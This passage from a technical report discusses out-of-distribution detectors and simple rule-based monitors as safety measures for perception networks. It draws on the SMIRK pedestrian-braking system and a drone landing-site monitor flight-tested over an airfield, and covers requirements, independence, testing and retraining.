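The detector should catch at least 76% of the network's false positives while wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in no more than about 6.7% of nearby images. It caught 97% of the false positives. Because the requirement is based on the network's errors, it does not assume that the network fails on every unfamiliar image or only on unfamiliar ones.

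The 0.1% limit is hard to interpret, though, because the false-positive rate depends on the mix of test images. About 97% of the internal test images showed a pedestrian. The network wrongly found a pedestrian in roughly one in ten of the 4,387 that did not. If half the images had shown no pedestrian, the same network's false-positive rate would have been near 5% instead of 0.42%. A limit on ghost braking per encounter with an object would be easier to connect to the hazard, because multiplying it by the number of such encounters per hour would give a rate that can be compared with a hazard budget.

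The team adapted its limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection and an example in AMLAS, then checked that they suited SMIRK. It did not calculate the limits from a tolerable accident rate, so the tests can show that SMIRK met them without showing that they are strict enough.

Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, proposes another way to connect a detector with a safety requirement. Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's outlier detection, uses a risk–coverage curve. For each threshold τ, it shows

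- coverage(τ) = (inputs accepted) / (all inputs)
- risk(τ) = (errors among accepted inputs) / (inputs accepted)

An engineer can find the thresholds at which the risk is low enough, then check whether the coverage is still useful. In the runway test described earlier, all three monitors together had 59% coverage and 17.7% risk. That combination would have failed a requirement of at most 5% risk, regardless of its AUROC.

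Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time may still fail often enough to cause serious hazards. In a safety-critical system, they would give more weight to missed OOD inputs than to overall AUROC. They also warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

### Flight tests over an airfield

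Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested a different kind of monitor in real flights, on their drone that checks landing sites for people. Most of the monitor consists of simple limits:

| Sub-monitor | Source of data | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | Satellite position and a terrain map | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | Flight controller | At most 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | Aircraft's attitude | Within 10° of vertical |
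| Location | Satellite position | Inside one of four overlapping zones |
| Image properties | Camera | Close to the training images |

Each limit controls something that affects the network's input images. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes a person's apparent shape. The zones kept the drone over an airfield with a plain background. The team chose the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement.

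The image monitor needed a statistical method. Like the OOD monitor in the runway test, it measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, which the team chose after interviewing experts on machine perception. The developers calculate a value from 0 to 1 for each property in every training image, fit a smooth curve called a beta distribution to the results, and mark the values beyond which they have too few examples to trust the network.

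If each property's limits exclude 1% of ordinary images, the four together could exclude up to 4%. An image can also be within every limit but have an unusual combination of values. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, with a cutoff that balances the network's accuracy against its availability.

The drone made twelve flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On half the flights, the team deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. The team labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. For images within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, the figures were 96% and 87%.

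This is good evidence that the limits separate conditions where the network works well from those where it works badly. The size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the team chose to make, so it doesn't predict the benefit in service. Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. For a landing aircraft, a missed person is the dangerous error, and none of the simple limits would reveal it. Several images of the same site would help, but only if the network doesn't miss the same person in all of them.

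On the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the fault. The highest edge value with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so any limit between these values would have separated every blurred image from every clear one. However, the test covered only one severe fault.

The team made both comparisons with recorded images after the flights, and the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. The flights therefore support a claim about which images to distrust, but they don't show that an aircraft would detect a problem and abort its landing in time.

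### Where detection enters the life cycle

SMIRK and the drone both used detection during operation. Hodge and colleagues argue that it also belongs in the earlier stages of development:

1. **Specification.** Engineers define the ODD, the detector's numerical requirement and the response to an alarm. They need to do this early because the alarm needs a route to a fallback or a person, which affects the design of the whole system.
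2. **Data management.** Detectors search the data for gaps, irrelevant items and wrong labels.
3. **Training and verification.** Detectors help find regions where the model performs badly. Developers can then collect more data or narrow the ODD. The results can also form part of the test for releasing the system.
4. **Operation.** The detector responds to single unfamiliar inputs, and slower checks look for gradual changes. Both can send developers back to the specification.

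One objective in EASA's guidance, quoted by Torens and colleagues, also includes "detection of OoD input data" among the requirements an applicant should specify for a trained component.

Using a detector early can also expose its problems. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection methods whose performance fell, in ways that were hard to predict, when the classifier they depended on was trained with unreliable labels. Many of the methods could not distinguish a misclassified familiar image from an unfamiliar one. A safety case that relies on such a detector therefore also needs evidence about the quality of the classifier's training labels.

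### Who checks the detector?

SMIRK's autoencoder is a trained model, so it is as hard to assure as the network it checks. According to Henriksson, the usual methods for reducing software risk in road vehicles fit such models badly. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, lists 75 techniques, and for the most demanding safety level, about two-thirds of them either can't be used for machine learning or would need changes.

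One answer is to put the detector through the same process as the model. Borg and colleagues test the network, the autoencoder and the rules together as one component. This is sensible because the hazard depends on what the combination does. It also revealed the added misses, which a separate AUROC for the autoencoder might not have shown. But the safety case still relies on a trained model, and a third model added to check the second would need to be trusted too.

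The detector also has its own operating domain. SMIRK's doesn't work below 10 m, so if the network first mistook a cone for a person at 9 m, the autoencoder would not prevent the car from braking. The detector's speed matters too. In the simulated drives, recognition took at most 52 ms, and a new image arrived every 100 ms. That margin is comfortable, but the true worst case could be longer than any time observed. Hodge and colleagues report that few papers on detectors give running times, and fewer consider the worst case.

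Simple rules are a more complete answer where they apply. The drone's height check is ordinary code, which engineers can test at 19.9 and 50.1 m. They still have to show that the height measurement is accurate and that the limits are right. But rules can't cover every unexpected input. For example, SMIRK's rule that pedestrians must be on the ground won't reject a cone standing on the road.

### Shared blind spots

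A detector protects against a model's failure only if it doesn't fail at the same moment. The probability of an unprotected error is

P(model fails and detector misses) = P(model fails) × P(detector misses, given that the model fails)

A safety case needs to measure how often the detector misses the model's own failures. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs and its detector misses 5% of all OOD inputs. Multiplying these rates suggests that undetected failures occur on 0.05% of inputs. But if the detector misses half of the model's failures, because both learned from the same images, the true figure is 0.5%, ten times higher. For ghost braking, SMIRK's tests measure the detector on the model's own failures by counting the false positives that remain after the detector has removed some.

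SMIRK's detector can't help with the other hazard, in which the network fails to detect a pedestrian, because the autoencoder examines only the parts of the image that the network has already identified as pedestrians.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a model from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance is closely tied to the model's. A separate detector can be more independent, though many are designed for one particular model. A separate detector is only partly independent if it uses the same camera and training data as the model, as SMIRK's detector does.

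A monitor is more independent of the network if it uses different sensors. The drone's height and speed monitors don't use the camera, so a dirty lens can't affect them. But Torens and colleagues ran the network and the monitors on the same onboard computer, and note that certification would require independent hardware. Their monitor for image properties has to use the same camera as the network because it checks that camera's images. Engineers can simplify this check and run it on another computer, but it can use only the information that the camera recorded.

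### Testing with examples of the unknown

No one can collect a representative sample of unforeseen events, so SMIRK's team approximated one by withholding some shapes from the developers. A detector tuned on cylinders was then tested on cubes and pyramids, which is a fairer test than more cylinders would have been. The verification data contained thousands of images of these shapes, but they came from only 40 scenarios, and images from the same scenario look much alike. If each scenario counts as one trial, 40 successes show with 95% confidence that the component fails in fewer than about 7% of such scenarios. This bound applies only to cubes and pyramids crossing an empty road in good weather.

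Developers can also create examples by damaging inputs on purpose, as the German team did with tape, or by using generative models to produce images near the edge of the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues consider this promising but warn that a generator trained on the existing data can repeat its biases. If a detector is built on a large pretrained model, that model's training data may have included the supposedly unknown objects, so the detector can do well in a test without being able to recognise anything new.

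Developers can instead claim less by deriving the ODD from the data, so that the system operates only where they have enough examples and test results. The German team partly did this by basing its height limits and image ranges on the training images. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which engineers who find a weakly covered region during verification revise the requirements or shrink the ODD to exclude it.

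A data-derived ODD makes the claim easier to support because it needs no assumption about what happens outside the ODD. However, it covers only the properties that developers measured, and the network can still make mistakes inside it. If the developers collected few images of construction workers, excluding such scenes from the ODD would prevent the car from driving past roadworks. For a pedestrian-braking system, the right response is to collect more images instead.

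### When the model changes

If SMIRK's developers retrained the autoencoder with the construction worker added to the training data, it would probably learn to reconstruct bright work clothes and so reject fewer workers. It might also become better at reconstructing an orange traffic cone, which would lower the cone's score, perhaps below 0.004. The old threshold and the old results for cones would then no longer be reliable.

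Retraining only the pedestrian network would matter too, even though the autoencoder's weights would stay the same. The network would make different errors and draw different boxes, so the autoencoder would receive different crops. Detectors that read a network's internal features depend on it even more directly. Henriksson found that detector performance varied with the stage of the network's training, so a result for one version of a network is weak evidence for the next.

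In Hodge and colleagues' approach, the model, the detector and the safety case may therefore all need updating together. If the change affects the ODD, developers have to return to the specification and repeat the steps that follow from it. Simple limits reduce this work. For example, a drone's height check stays valid when its network is retrained for the same range of heights, although the team still has to show that the new network works throughout that range.

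Once the developers have used the construction worker to correct a fault, they also can no longer use that figure to test how SMIRK treats a person it has never seen. They would need a new figure for the next verification, but the simulator's catalogue has none left because the first version used all eight pedestrians and all five shapes.
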